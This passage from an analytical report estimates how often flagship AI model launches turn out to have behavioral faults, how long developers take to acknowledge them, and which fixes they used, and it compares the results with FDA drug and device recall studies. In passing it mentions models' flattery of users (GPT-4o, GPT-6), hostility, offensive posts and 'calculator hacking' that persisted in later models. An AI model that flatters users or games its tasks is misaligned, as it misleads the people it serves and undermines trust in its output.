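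S(t) = ∏ (nᵢ − dᵢ) / nᵢ, over all problem days tᵢ up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of models under observation just before day tᵢ, dᵢ is the number that have their first problem that day, and S(t) is the estimated share still free of problems after day t.

Suppose a developer has launched five models. One showed a problem on day 10 and another on day 40. A third launched 20 days ago and has shown none. The other two have gone 100 days without one.

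| Day | Under observation | First problems | Share that got past this day | Still free of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 53% |

The estimate includes the newest model at day 10 but not at day 40, because the model hasn't been out that long. This gives an estimated 47% chance of a problem by day 40. Assuming the newest model had no problem by then would give 40% (two of five), and leaving it out entirely would give 50% (two of four).

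The same calculation is possible for the 52 flagship launches, using the day on which the developer acknowledged a problem that had come with the launch. Those days are 6 for Grok 4, 7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8 for GPT-5, 14 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 31 for GPT-4 Turbo, 55 for GPT-5.4, 82 for GPT-5.2 and 168 for GPT-5.1. If observation of every other model continues to the end of November 2026, the estimates are:

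| Days since launch | Estimated share with an acknowledged problem |
|---|---|
| 8 | 6% |
| 31 | 10% |
| 82 | 14% |
| 168 | 16% |

The final figure is barely above the simple rate of 15% because only a few of the 52 launches were recent enough for their short follow-up to affect the result. The final figure's standard error is about five percentage points.

For an individual new model, though, the short follow-up matters a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra, which Releasebot lists under November 17 and 18, had been public for less than two weeks at the end of the month. By the same point after release, developers had acknowledged faults in only three of the eight launches that later counted as problems. GPT-6 Astra had been in use for almost three months, longer than developers took to acknowledge faults in seven of the eight.

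These estimates are too weak to support a more precise analysis. D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method, all doubtful here. The first is that the time when observation of a model ends is unrelated to its risk of a problem, but a developer may replace a troublesome model sooner. The second is that early and late launches face the same risk, but OpenAI has disclosed more since 2025. The third is that exact dates are available, but many aren't.

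The result also depends on when observation ends. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on day 119, seven weeks before it published its account of the goblins. If observation ended at retirement, GPT-5.1 would count as a clean launch and the 16% would fall to about 14%. OpenAI also plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from the main ChatGPT products on December 23, 167 days after launch. A fault that takes a year to notice is unlikely to be traced to either model.

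### Why the known delays are short

Delays are known only for faults that somebody found. In a hypothetical set of 200 faults, in models that each stay in use for 150 days, half are obvious and take an average of ten days to find, while the rest are subtle and take an average of 1,000 days. If each fault's daily chance of discovery is constant, people will find nearly all of the obvious faults but only about 14 of the subtle ones before the models retire. The median delay among the known faults will be about eight days. If the models stayed in use indefinitely, the median for all 200 would be about 34 days, and a quarter of the faults would take nearly two years or longer to find.

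The real table has the same bias toward easily noticed faults, such as Grok's posts about Hitler. It may never include a date for a fault that makes a model slightly worse at an uncommon task.

Small faults are harder to tell apart when several occur at once. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Three changes it had made affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

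Faults that a developer catches before launch, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's, don't appear in the table either, because there is no delay to measure.

### The fixes developers used

The next table sorts the 23 cases by their main fix. Some developers used several.

| Main fix | Cases | Changed the weights in use? | Days to fix | Known to persist or return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | GPT-4o's flattery, o4-mini's flags | Yes | 5 and ≤6 | GPT-4o's flattery |
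| Retraining or a new model | GPT-4 Turbo's laziness, GPT-5 Instant's responses to distress, GPT-5.2 Instant's tone | Yes | 57 to 82 | None |
| System prompt | Grok's two sets of offensive posts, Grok 4's searches, Claude Code's length limit | No | Under 1 to 6 | None |
| Filter or automatic check | Grok's photographs, GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions | No | 20 and ≤42 | Grok's photographs |
| Withdrawn or limited feature | Bing Chat's hostility, Gemini's pictures, goblins | No | 10 to 123 | Goblins |
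| Repaired server, software or setting | Claude's three serving bugs, GPT-5.2's thinking time, Claude Code's effort and lost reasoning | No | 8 to 48 | None |
| Not disclosed | GPT-5's manner, GPT-5.3 Instant's teasers, GPT-6's flattery | Unknown | 8 to 21 | None |

In 15 of the 23 cases, the main fix changed only the product layer. In five others, it changed the weights. Two of these five fixes were rollbacks, which each took less than a week because the older weights already existed. The other three needed new training and took between eight and twelve weeks. A developer with no acceptable earlier version to restore may therefore have to rely on prompts and filters for a couple of months.

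System-prompt changes were the fastest fixes, mostly because they addressed faults that were easy to undo. In three of the four cases, the developer removed a bad instruction that it, or someone working there, had recently added. In the fourth case, Grok 4, the developer had to add new instructions to correct behavior that appeared with the new model.

Withdrawing a feature can stop a problem quickly without fixing its cause. Google, for example, turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people for about six months. Microsoft similarly capped Bing Chat's conversations to avoid the conditions in which the model turned hostile.

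Several problems came back. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would refine its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users still thought ChatGPT's flattery was as bad as ever, although the writer found otherwise in five tests. OpenAI's correction to GPT-6 the following month suggests that the users were right about at least some versions.

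The goblin habit returned in GPT-5.5 because the model had already learned it when OpenAI found the cause. Williams and colleagues found that calculator hacking, which isn't among the 23 cases, also persisted in later models.

None of the repairs to servers, software or settings is known to have failed afterward. But the bug behind Claude's dropped tokens came to light only when engineers removed an earlier workaround. A fault in the weights that is covered by a prompt or filter could reappear in the same way if a later engineer removes the prompt or filter without knowing why it was added.

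### Drugs and medical devices

Researchers have better follow-up data for products that need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) than for AI models. To study drugs, they start with every new drug approved in a given period and look for later safety actions, so drugs without any problem still count in the total.

According to the abstract katheride reproduced in *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues extended the period to 2019 and counted the same kinds of action in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, published in February 2026.

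Two studies matched the FDA's list of authorized AI medical devices to recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched recall records in November 2024. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed devices until August 2024 and also collected adverse-event reports and manufacturers' safety notices.

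| Study | Products followed | Share affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 drugs, for a median of 11.7 years | 32.0% | Median of 4.2 years to the first event |
| Doernberg and colleagues | 560 drugs, for a median of 12.1 years | 23.2% | 91 of the 130 affected drugs had an action within 5 years |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 AI-enabled devices | 6.3% | 43.4% of recalls within a year of clearance |
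| Ren and colleagues | 903 AI-enabled devices | 4.8% | Median of 458 days to recall |

For the eight flagship launches with a known problem, the median time to acknowledgement was about three weeks. Problems with drugs take longer to come to light, partly because of real differences in how drugs and AI models reach people and get changed. Most approval trials for drugs involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, so rare or slow side effects emerge only as more people take the drug for longer (Fortune, 2017). An AI model can reach a huge number of people almost at once. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the GPT-4o rollback. The company can also change its model within hours, while the FDA has to gather evidence before it acts.

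But the length of follow-up also matters. In Downing and colleagues' study, about three-quarters of the drugs that had a safety event had their first one more than two and a half years after approval. A study that followed each drug for only 119 days, the time GPT-5.1 stayed in ChatGPT, would have missed most of these problems and reported a median delay of no more than 119 days for the few it found.

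A 2007 law strengthened the FDA's monitoring of drug safety. Doernberg and colleagues found that, among drugs with a safety action within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years afterward. When they included drugs without any action, they found no statistically significant difference in timing. A shorter delay among known cases is therefore weak evidence that anyone has become faster at finding problems.

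Lee and colleagues found that 6.3% of the devices had been recalled, but many were new and had been followed for only a short time. Using a Kaplan–Meier analysis, which accounts for differences in follow-up, they estimated that 8.2% would be recalled within five years.

The definition of a problem can change the rate even more. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early on limited evidence. Of these, 69.2% later had a safety action as the paper defines it, which includes any new entry under "warnings and precautions" on the label. If only boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals counted, the rate would be at most 23% (12 of the 52 drugs).

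Recalls are a much narrower category than behavioral fixes. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers hadn't labeled as recalls, and most of the fixes in the table above were updates of that kind. No developer fully withdrew any of the 52 flagships because of a confirmed behavioral problem, so the closest equivalent to the recall rate is zero. Counting Anthropic's three-week withdrawal of Fable 5, which the government ordered, would make it one in 52, or 2%. By coincidence, Ren and colleagues found a similar recall rate of 2.1% for software-only devices, compared with 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware.

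The device recalls also indicate how much outsiders can learn from public complaints. Of the 43 devices that manufacturers recalled, 22 had no matching adverse-event report or safety notice, before or after the recall, in the databases that Ren and colleagues searched. This was despite manufacturers being legally required to report certain device problems to the FDA. AI developers' reporting duties are newer and narrower, so the share of AI faults that leave no public trace could easily be larger.
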